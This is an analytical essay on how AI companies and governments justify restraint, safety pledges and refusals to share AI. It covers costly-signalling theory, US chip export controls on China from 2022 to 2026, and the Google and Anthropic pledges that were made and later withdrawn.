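# How AI developers and governments publicly justify restraint, safety pledges and refusals to share AI

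## What AI restraint is, and how a public justification for it works

Restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) is an actor's choice not to build, train, release, sell or permit something that it could have, even though it loses money, time or influence by holding back. The actor is usually a company that develops AI models, or a government with power over such companies. Because of these losses, it normally owes somebody an explanation. Shareholders want to know why a finished product has not been released, and a foreign buyer wants to know why its order was not filled. The reason an actor gives in public is its justification.

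Three examples come from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. In 2023 it made a pause pledge, a public promise to stop training or deployment if its safeguards were not adequate. In April 2026 it let only selected technology partners use a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the model's cyber capabilities too advanced for general release, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts. Giving access in steps, by model size, user group or function, is called staged release. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) mentions the third example, a dispute earlier in 2026 between Anthropic and a customer, the Pentagon, over the use of Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal activities. The fourth example is a United States government rule that requires a licence to export the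 most advanced AI chips to China, which the government can refuse to grant. Rules that require a licence to export goods, software or technology are called export controls.

Restraint is also a refusal to share when it denies others access to a model, a service or computing hardware. Examples include keeping Mythos from the public, turning down the Pentagon's terms and denying a chip. A pledge to pause training doesn't count, because there is no model to share if nobody trains one. Most of the disputes concern frontier models, which are the most capable models at the time or close to it.

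A public justification may or may not be the actual motive, which outsiders have to infer from the actor's conduct, its timing and what the actor gives up. Anthropic said it limited Mythos so that defenders could get ahead of the model's offensive potential before less careful developers had something equivalent. The debate around *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, a newsletter post by the AI critic Gary Marcus, produced a rival explanation, that the limit was part of a "scare, hype, release" publicity routine supposedly seven years old. Both explanations fitted the facts on the day of the announcement, and both could be true, since a company can fear misuse and also welcome the publicity. Sometimes an actor also publicly denies a particular motive. When Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026, a spokeswoman told *Time* that the change had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute,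 according to TBPN Digest, but outsiders had no direct way to check that.

### Reasons and the people who hear them

A moral justification appeals to harm, duty or rights, whoever bears the harm. A developer that refuses to let its model select human targets gives a reason of this kind, which applies whatever the targets' nationality. A national-interest justification appeals to the security, power or prosperity of the actor's own country. In a post on two possible versions of 2028, for example, Anthropic asks American policymakers to tighten export controls further, so that the United States keeps its advantage in computing power and democracies set the rules for AI. Other actors cite a law or procedure, such as a statute that forbids the sale or a company policy that requires another round of tests. Some say only that the system is not ready yet.

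These reasons stop applying under different conditions. An actor that says a system is "not ready yet" concedes that release will come, and loses that reason when the tests come out well. A legal reason lasts as long as the law, and leaves open what the actor would do if the law changed. A moral reason has no end date, which makes it the hardest to drop gracefully. National-interest reasons for denying technology tend to lapse because rivals catch up. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* argues that export controls and rules on access to cloud computing raise the cost of acquiring a dangerous capability and so delay it for a limited time, which is best used to build safeguards and defences further downstream. If that is right, a government that denies chips can honestly promise little more than delay, and its critics may fairly ask how it is using the time.

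Nearly every kind of restraint faces the race argument, the claim that slowing down lets a rival, usually China, get ahead. The premise that the rival must not win counts against a pause at home but in favour of denying that rival chips. A government can therefore refuse both to slow down and to share for the same reason.

An actor rarely gets to choose a single audience. Voters, customers, employees, investors, rival firms, allies and adversaries can all read the same statement, and what pleases some of them will annoy others:

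- Investors may hear a moral refusal as lost revenue, while employees who joined for the company's principles hear it as the company keeping its word.
- A national-interest reason reassures voters and security officials. Foreign customers who read it learn that their own access depends on another country's advantage.
- "Not ready yet" offends hardly anyone, but a rival firm may take it as an opening.

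Governments have the same problem. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, examine American statements about "democratic AI", which tie the technology to human rights, civil liberties and privacy. These statements convey a commitment to those values, but they also risk a rift with partner countries that do not share them and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

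An adversary may also interpret a company's statement to its customers as national policy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts interpreted the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Although DeepMind is a private laboratory based in Britain and owned by Google, the analysts treated its capability as an extension of American state power. Patell and Guest use "restraint" in a narrower sense, to mean an American decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave the United States the means. They expect the objection that reassuring an adversary is an undue concession, and they answer it on national-interest grounds, arguing that reassurance benefits the United States by making a preventive war less likely. A later section reports polls and experiments on which reasons persuade the public.

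### When a costly act is believable

Statements are easy to make, and an insincere developer can issue the same one as a sincere developer. A costly signal is better evidence of sincerity because an insincere actor would find it too costly to send. The idea comes from labour economics. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones but can see how much schooling they have. Unproductive workers are worth 1 to the employer and productive workers 2. A quantity *y* of schooling costs the unproductive worker *y* and the productive worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose schooling reaches a threshold, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else. The unproductive worker forgoes schooling if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and the productive worker enrols if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1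 and 2. Schooling then sorts the applicants perfectly, although in this example it does not make them more productive.

Spence points out that if schooling cost both groups the same, both would respond to the employer's offer in the same way, and the employer could learn nothing from their schooling. Similarly, for a developer's or government's act to show sincerity, the benefit of being believed must be greater than what a sincere actor gives up by taking it, but less than what an insincere actor would give up.

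Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to a developer, in customers, recruits and goodwill from regulators. A sincere developer loses 6 by holding back a model. An insincere one loses 14, because it badly wants the sales it gives up and doesn't value avoiding the harm. The sincere developer therefore holds the model back for a net gain of 4, while the insincere one releases its model to avoid a net loss of 4. An audience that initially thought half of all developers were sincere can now be certain which ones are.

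Now let the insincere developer's cost fall from 14 to 8, perhaps because the model was expensive to run and would have earned little. Holding back leaves it 2 ahead, so it holds back too. The audience sees two identical acts and is where it started, at one half. Changing a different number can also spoil the signal:

| Benefit of being believed | Cost if sincere | Cost if insincere | Who holds back | What the audience learns |
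| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6 | 14 | Only the sincere | Who is sincere |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | Both | Nothing |
| 16 | 6 | 14 | Both | Nothing |
| 10 | 12 | 14 | Neither | Nothing |

In the last row a sincere developer releases its model because proof has become too dear, so a release does not show bad faith.

The arithmetic works only if the audience knows the costs, and with AI companies it mostly does not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that his company had Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and that holding it back lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, as Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports. The sacrifice may well have been large, but the estimate comes from the company that wants credit for it, and nobody can check what would have happened if Claude had been released in 2022. A company may also not have meant to signal at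 all. Spence's applicants need not think of themselves as signalling when they go to school, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may see the costs differently from governments.

### Four ways to pay

Costs also differ in when they fall due and in whether later conduct changes them. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), separated two cases. A leader can tie their hands, so that they suffer later if they do not follow through, or they can sink costs at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that two yes-or-no properties make four combinations and named the missing pair instalment costs and reducible costs. CSET carried the scheme over to AI, with examples such as these:

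| Kind of cost | When the actor pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Example in AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it falls due only if the actor breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | At once | No | Large investments in testbeds and other test facilities |
| Instalment | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; tools that account for the chips in data centres |
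| Reducible | At once | Yes, the actor can win some of it back | Investment in more interpretable models |

Real cases mix these types of signal. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an instalment cost. Anthropic's early delay of Claude looks mostly like an instalment cost, since the lost revenue kept growing and Anthropic could not recover it through later good behaviour. A company that announces such a delay and promises conditions for ending it also ties its hands. In Quek's experiments, all four types of signal raised credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. He studied international politics, so the result may not transfer to companies. If it does, small sacrifices will seldom make a developer much more credible.

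Patell and Guest doubt that sunk or instalment costs could reassure an adversary who fears American AI dominance. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, because it can exploit its advantage afterwards. It would therefore accept the same costs, feign restraint and wait. This is the third row of the numerical example, with a benefit large enough to outweigh the difference in costs. The underlying difficulty, which they call the power shift problem, is that costs that look heavy today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far stronger. They think reducible costs are more promising, such as assets in escrow that the United States would forfeit if it broke its commitment, though the sums might have to be enormous.

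Their type shift problem is that a signal can show an audience what an actor intends now, but those intentions can change, and so can the people who hold them. Even a sincere promise is therefore weaker evidence about the future than it looks. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, argues similarly that the loosened pause pledge failed once it became a disadvantage, without anyone having to lie.

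A pledge can be credible even if the company making it is insincere. In Patell and Guest's formal model of tied hands, both types make the promise, so an audience can't tell them apart by it. Both keep it if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the aggressive type's gain. If a company would gain 10 by breaking a pledge but face a penalty of 12, it keeps the pledge even if it is cynical. The audience can then judge the pledge by its penalty without having to guess the company's motives.

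### Audience costs

The penalty for breaking a public promise is often an audience cost, which is the support a leader or company loses by publicly committing to something and then backing down. The term comes from the study of international crises. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a confrontation in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows the longer the public confrontation has run. He later defined audience costs, in a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Audience cost*, as "domestic political costs" that a leader may incur by escalating a dispute or making a threat and then not following through. The expectation of that penalty makes the commitment informative. In the standard version, which *Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience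 cost* restates, only leaders who place a high value on fighting will start a crisis they might have to abandon in public. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states because they have stronger domestic audiences.

Applying Fearon's idea to AI restraint extends it in two ways. Fearon had threats in mind, whereas an AI commitment is usually a promise to hold back. The audience may also be a company's staff and customers, who can resign or cancel more easily than voters can remove a government. The idea may not work in either case. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain by it, and other states can impose consequences only while the promise-breaker still needs them. Customers may likewise not punish a company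 for dropping a safety pledge if they care more about getting a better product. Experiments on backing down, discussed later, bear on how often audiences actually punish broken commitments.

### Five questions for each case

The same questions apply to every case that follows, whether the actor is a company or a government.

1. What did the actor give up? A refusal that cost nothing is weak evidence of anything, and the actor's own estimate of the cost needs checking.
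2. Whom did it address? The named audience and the one that mattered may differ.
3. Which reason did it give: moral, national-interest, legal or procedural, or "not ready yet"?
4. What rival explanation exists? Publicity, commercial advantage, a shortage of computing power or pressure from a government may account for the same act.
5. What happened afterwards? The actor may have kept to its position, reversed it or let it lapse, and its audiences may or may not have made it pay.

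## Refusing chips and AI services to China, 2022 to 2026

American companies design most of the chips that train frontier models, and since October 2022 the US government has barred them from selling the best ones to China without a licence. It has since widened the restrictions, extended them to most of the world, withdrawn that extension, allowed some of the sales it had barred, and restricted the renting of chips abroad. Officials under two presidents justified nearly all of these decisions by saying that America needed to stay ahead in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have also turned away Chinese customers, for reasons that only partly match the government's.

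### Why chips

Training a frontier model takes data, skilled people, algorithms and enormous computing power. A government can do little to stop the first three at a border, since anybody can copy a file, people change employers and researchers publish algorithms. Computing power depends on chips, which are physical objects that a developer needs by the tens of thousands and few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

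The United States has influence over this chain because foreign factories use American designs, software and machinery. The country itself makes only about 10 per cent of the world's chips, according to President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used this influence in the export rules it announced on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules required licences for advanced AI chips, including some made in foreign factories.

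The bureau also tried to stop China from making its own advanced chips. Suppliers now needed a licence to equip a factory in China that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers are more advanced). If the factory was Chinese-owned, officials would apply a "presumption of denial", meaning they would refuse unless the applicant gave a strong reason not to. American citizens needed a licence even to help such a factory.

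### The small yard

The bureau gave both military and moral reasons. It stated that China used these chips to produce advanced weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, added that China was using its computing power to track and surveil its own citizens. This last reason is moral because the people it would protect are Chinese.

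The bureau could not tell from a chip what its buyer would use it for, so it restricted chips mainly by performance. As a result, Chinese hospitals and online shops lost access to the best chips, as the army did. Sullivan's speeches support different answers on whether this civilian loss was a side effect or part of the purpose.

Three weeks before the rules came out, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, told a technology summit that the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", on which staying a couple of generations ahead was enough. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. He also said export controls had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips in military equipment, and he cited this as proof that such controls could hurt an adversary as well as prevent harm.

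Keeping the largest possible lead is a broader reason for refusal than keeping chips from weapons designers. It applies to every buyer in China, because any Chinese progress narrows the lead, even if the military doesn't benefit. In April 2023, though, Sullivan described the policy as "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict protection for a narrow range of technologies. He said the controls covered only technology that could tilt the military balance and were not the "technology blockade" that Beijing alleged.

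Beijing says the military reason is a pretext for containment. The day after the October 2022 announcement, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. In March 2023, Xi Jinping spoke of Western "containment, encirclement and suppression". In an opinion column for the state broadcaster CGTN, Lamb (2022) called the wider American strategy a "recipe for global disorder".

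Some American law firms used similar terms, though they had no diplomatic point to make. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls* (2022), a note to clients, described the rules as a new approach to "technology containment". Gibson Dunn's *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022) predicted an "effective embargo" on what China needed to make certain advanced chips and supercomputers. Total trade with China had just set a record, as Sullivan could fairly reply, but that total includes goods such as soybeans and toys, so it is little evidence of whether one industry has lost its most important input.

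Beijing also complains that Washington stretches "national security" to cover ordinary commerce. China took this complaint to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States answered that the organisation should not review a national security decision. One of Sullivan's premises gives the complaint some force. He wrote in a later *Foreign Affairs* article that China has no meaningful separation between its military and civilian realms, so civilian breakthroughs feed directly into its security apparatus. If so, almost any useful technology belongs inside the small yard, and it is hard to see where the yard would end. But Beijing cannot easily deny the premise, because it has long promoted "military-civil fusion" as its own policy.

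The controls expanded in October 2023. Nvidia had designed slower chips that fell just below the 2022 limits, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits to catch them. It also barred exports to third countries when the chips were for a company headquartered in China. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that met the new limits.

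### Ranking the rest of the world

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion rule. It sorted nearly every country into three groups. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), the rule exempted 18 allies, including Britain, France and Japan, capped exports to about 120 countries, and barred exports to adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

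The cap limited how much computing power could be shipped under licence to each country in the middle group. The bureau measures chips by "total processing performance", which rises with the number of operations a chip can do each second and with the precision of those operations. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a company could avoid the national cap by qualifying as a trusted data-centre operator. To qualify, it had to meet requirements on ownership, staff and supply chains, and a cybersecurity standard that the US government uses for its own sensitive systems. The rule also required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model.

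The bureau relied on American intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. It also acknowledged that the same models could improve access to healthcare, education and food, and promised "responsible diffusion" to trustworthy users. This reason was more generous than the one it had given for refusing China, but governments in the middle group still learned that the United States trusted them less than their neighbours.

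The caps applied to some European Union members, including Poland and Portugal, but exempted others, including France and Germany. On the day the caps were published, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the whole union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. They accepted that American security was a legitimate aim but disputed that capping Poland served it. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, argued that the caps would weaken America's position by sending buyers elsewhere.

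China's commerce ministry repeated its complaint that the United States was overstretching the concept of national security. Beijing also had an argument more likely to appeal to the countries whose chip imports the Diffusion rule capped. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that keep other countries from developing AI, and Xi has since called AI a potential "international public good". This argument is stronger against the Diffusion rule than against the 2022 controls, because a country with no plans to attack anyone may reasonably ask why its hospitals should have less computing power so that America can stay ahead. Chinese developers give Beijing's position some substance by releasing many of their models' weights for anyone to download, though this also wins them users.

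China also restricts exports of its own strategic goods. Since August 2023 it has required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, and in October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths. It said both measures protected its national security and interests, much the same justification it rejects when the United States uses it.

Days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American innovators and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", accepting the capped countries' objection almost word for word. The rule was not formally repealed until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

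### Selling for the sake of the lead

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell even the H20 to China. In July it reversed itself and promised licences, and in August President Trump announced that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the reversal on CNBC by saying that the United States would keep its best chips and sell China enough of the lesser ones to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

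In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) had given a broader version of this reasoning, arguing that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. The plan envisaged allies as the customers and called for tighter enforcement against adversaries. But the same argument could also be used to justify selling to China, because a large ecosystem needs users and China has many developers.

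The larger concession concerned the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 the bureau replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It attached several conditions:

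- Exports must not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers. China could therefore receive at most a third of the two countries' combined total.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that forbidden users cannot reach the chips remotely.

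The bureau called the change necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, a reason similar to the one it had given in 2022 for refusing the sales. But it now wanted a smaller lead. One purpose of the new conditions was to ensure that the destination's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. This standard is far from "as large of a lead as possible" and close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. The bureau also stopped giving a human rights reason. Its explanation of the January rule does not mention surveillance, although the H200 can do anything that the chips on the 2022 list could.

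Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, defended the change by arguing that controls should evolve with technology and that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports. Lobbying and revenue may also explain the change. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the sales for months, and the government took 25 per cent through a tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China. The tariff is hard to reconcile with a security rationale, because it does not make the chips any less useful to an army.

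The licences raise the same doubt. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* describes data that a congressional committee released in November 2026. Nvidia and AMD had asked to export 3.4 million chips to China, and the bureau had approved nearly 880,000. It cut Alibaba's share from about 950,000 chips to 75,000, which suggests that the review was more than a formality. But it approved all 150,000 chips that Tencent wanted, although the Pentagon had listed Tencent as a Chinese military company since January 2025. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three unnamed people say that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

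A separate rule shows that controls justified by security can still be negotiated. In September 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to subsidiaries in which they own at least half. After Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce that autumn, it suspended the extension for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025), while China suspended its new rare-earth controls. The truce may have been good for both sides, but it made it harder to tell foreigners that such controls are based on security and have nothing to do with trade.

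### Do refusing and selling work?

The case for refusal depends on three assumptions: that chips matter to Chinese military power, that the controls keep them out, and that China cannot soon replace them. The first is plausible for AI in general, though most of the evidence is secret. The controls have a mixed record of keeping chips out. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent them in neighbouring countries, and smugglers moved others. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) found that domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market by August 2026. Critics blame the controls for this. The controls probably did help Chinese chipmakers by removing the competition, but Beijing had made semiconductor independence a goal years before 2022, so nobody can say how much of the growth they caused.

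Supporters of selling chips to China argue that sales keep the country dependent on American technology. Chinese developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips would find it hard to switch, domestic chipmakers would lose customers, and Nvidia would earn money for research. Huang argued that shutting American firms out would only help their Chinese competitors. The export applications covered 3.4 million chips, which suggests that Chinese companies badly wanted American hardware.

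The Chinese government did not want Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H20 chip. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had found Lutnick's "addicted" remark insulting and had begun to discourage purchases. His justification may have reassured Americans who thought the sale too soft, but it also gave China a reason to refuse the chips.

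Beijing handled the H200 in a similar way. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal". Li (2026) found the same in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, even as the number of licensed buyers grew. In August China began admitting some chips under its own import licences. James reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries but had to keep most of their US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. According to Financial Express, by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

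The dependence argument thus seems right about Chinese companies but wrong about their government, which can overrule them. Dependence gives Washington leverage only if it might cut off the supply, and a buyer who expects that has good reason not to become dependent. The United States had already cut off or restricted supply in 2022, 2023 and April 2025. Perhaps steady sales from the start would have produced the dependence that Lutnick hoped for, but by 2026 it was probably too late to test this.

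Refusing to sell China the newest chips while selling it older ones is at least consistent if the older chips are too weak to matter militarily but good enough that Chinese buyers choose them over domestic ones. It is doubtful that any chip meets both conditions, because the better an American chip is at displacing Chinese ones, the more it adds to the capability the controls are meant to limit.

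Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from licensed chip sales to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. On 17 November, a week after Huang's departure, its interim chief executive announced, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, as saying that China had already largely refused delivery. Nvidia may therefore have been giving up a business that had little future.

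### Renting instead of buying

While US policymakers debated chip sales to China, Chinese companies rented computing power abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. Companies built data centres there and sold the computing power to customers in China. The chips never entered China, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules.

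In November 2026 the administration moved to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said the United States wanted global adoption of American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes" while keeping sensitive technology from threatening its security. This statement combines the arguments for selling and for refusing but does not settle how to choose between them.

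Exporters now need a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the H200 policy, the bureau had licensed more than a thousand times as many chips for sale to Chinese customers. The difference is partly explained by the fact that a foreign data centre may hold newer chips that the United States has never allowed China to buy. But a government that feared Chinese computing power in itself would probably not have approved the H200 sales.

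The rule created a new, much smaller group of distrusted countries. Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. The rule exempts chips for American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements, so a Malaysian firm may need a licence where its American competitor does not. The bureau can defend the exemption on the grounds that it can punish an American parent company more easily. The exemption still gives the competitor a commercial advantage, and the Malaysian firm will probably suspect that this was intended. Malaysia had shown some willingness to cooperate shortly before the rule appeared, when its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

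The legal justification is weaker than the security one. The bureau says its October 2023 rule already banned this kind of renting, which would mean that many companies had unknowingly broken the law for three years. Lawyers have met the claim with some derision. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "countermeasures" to protect the country's sovereignty, security and development interests.

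### Companies that turn away Chinese customers

American AI companies refused Chinese users before any rule on rented chips required them to. OpenAI had never listed China among the countries where it offered its services, but many Chinese developers reached its models through its API, the interface that lets other software use them. In June 2024 it warned these developers that it would block their traffic from 9 July. It said publicly that it was enforcing its existing list of supported countries. OpenAI thus avoided taking a position on China but left people guessing about its motives. Chinese competitors quickly offered the developers free credits to switch. The refusal had a large gap from the start, because Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, said it would not change its own service, which gave eligible Chinese customers access to the same models.

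Anthropic went further in September 2025, citing the national interest. It barred companies from using its services, wherever they operated, if they were more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries it doesn't support, such as China. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also argued that they might use Claude for military purposes or train rival models on its answers, which is known as distillation.

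An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That would be a serious sacrifice, though the figure is Anthropic's own. The rule may also serve Anthropic's commercial interests, since preventing distillation, which the announcement gives as a reason, protects its business as well as the country. Ownership is also a crude test of risk. A Singaporean firm with a passive Chinese majority shareholder loses access, while a firm with a 40 per cent Chinese stake and close ties to Beijing might keep it. In June 2026 a US government order cut off foreign access to two Claude models on a different basis, which a later section describes.

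In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that China trails in producing advanced chips and that refusing to sell them to it preserves the gap. Democracies can then use their lead to build powerful AI more carefully and still stay ahead. The government itself seldom gives this reason, which appeals both to the national interest and to the moral claim that everyone would gain from safer AI. Amodei compared selling the chips for the sake of market share to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American company had made the casings.

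This is a better answer to the race argument than most, because it treats the lead as something to use up. But none of the export rules obliges an American developer to use it by slowing down, testing longer or sharing safety research, and each developer is also racing American rivals. If OpenAI and Google will not wait, a year's lead over Chinese companies gives Anthropic little room to slow down. The Trump administration, which enforces the controls, wants the lead for a different purpose, which its action plan describes as "global dominance". Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead also leaves no obvious point at which to start using it.

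Withholding chips and AI services from China may also make it harder to agree with Beijing on common limits, and those limits would provide more time than any lead. A defender of the controls could answer that China has more reason to negotiate when it is short of chips. There is too little evidence from the period since 2022 to tell which view is right.

A company could make the argument credible by publicly committing to slow down under stated conditions, so that outsiders could check whether it was using the lead to work on safety. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and loosened it a month after Amodei published his essay.

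## Two pledges made and withdrawn: Google on weapons, Anthropic on pausing

Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons a year before Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause. Both companies had given moral reasons for their pledges. Both pointed to competition when they withdrew them, but they meant different competitors, and Anthropic argued its case in much more detail.

### Google and the drone footage

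Google made its pledge after protests by its staff. The company had developed AI to analyse military drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. About a week later, on 7 June, Pichai published the company's AI principles.

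Besides seven general aims, Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause overall harm or are likely to
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

The first item had an exception that let Google proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google made no such exception for weapons, so on a plain reading it would refuse to build one even if it thought the weapon would do more good than harm. This is a strict moral justification, because it concerns what Google itself does, regardless of what anyone else builds.

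Digital Trends quotes Pichai describing the principles as "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions. Google would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* notes that Pichai did not specify how Google or its parent company, Alphabet, would be held accountable for following the principles. In practice, employees were the most likely to enforce them, since they had just shown that they would resign.

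The pledge cost Google some business. It gave up Maven, and in October 2018 it declined to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so it might not have won all of that work anyway. An alternative explanation for the pledge is that Google needed to keep its engineers. The timing fits, but executives may have both wanted to calm their staff and agreed with them.

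In February 2025 the company replaced the principles in a post, Google's *Responsible AI*. The key phrases of 2018 and 2025 compare as follows:

| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | "we will not design or deploy AI in the following application areas", with weapons on the list | No mention |
| Weighing harm | "proceed only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks" | "carefully assessing whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks" |
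| Governments and the military | "we will continue our work with governments and the military in many other areas" | Companies and governments should create AI that "supports national security" |
| Reason | AI should be "socially beneficial" | "a global competition taking place for AI leadership"; "democracies should lead in AI development" |

The loss of the weapons exclusion matters most. In 2018, Google already weighed benefits against risks across its AI work, but it ruled out weapons whatever the balance. Without that exclusion, a weapons project can go ahead if Google judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Google kept a promise to stay consistent with international law and human rights, but it never told readers that it had dropped the exclusions, so someone who had not read the 2018 list would not have noticed. It wrote that it was updating the principles "to focus on three core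 tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress.

The new justification is also incomplete. If democracies should lead in AI, Google may have a duty to help democratic governments, but the 2018 principles already allowed much of that help. To justify weapons work, Google would have had to argue that democratic armies cannot keep up unless companies like Google build weapons for them. That may be true, but Google didn't argue it. The justification is even weaker for surveillance, because the old principles barred only surveillance that violated accepted norms, and it is hard to see why a democracy would need that kind to lead.

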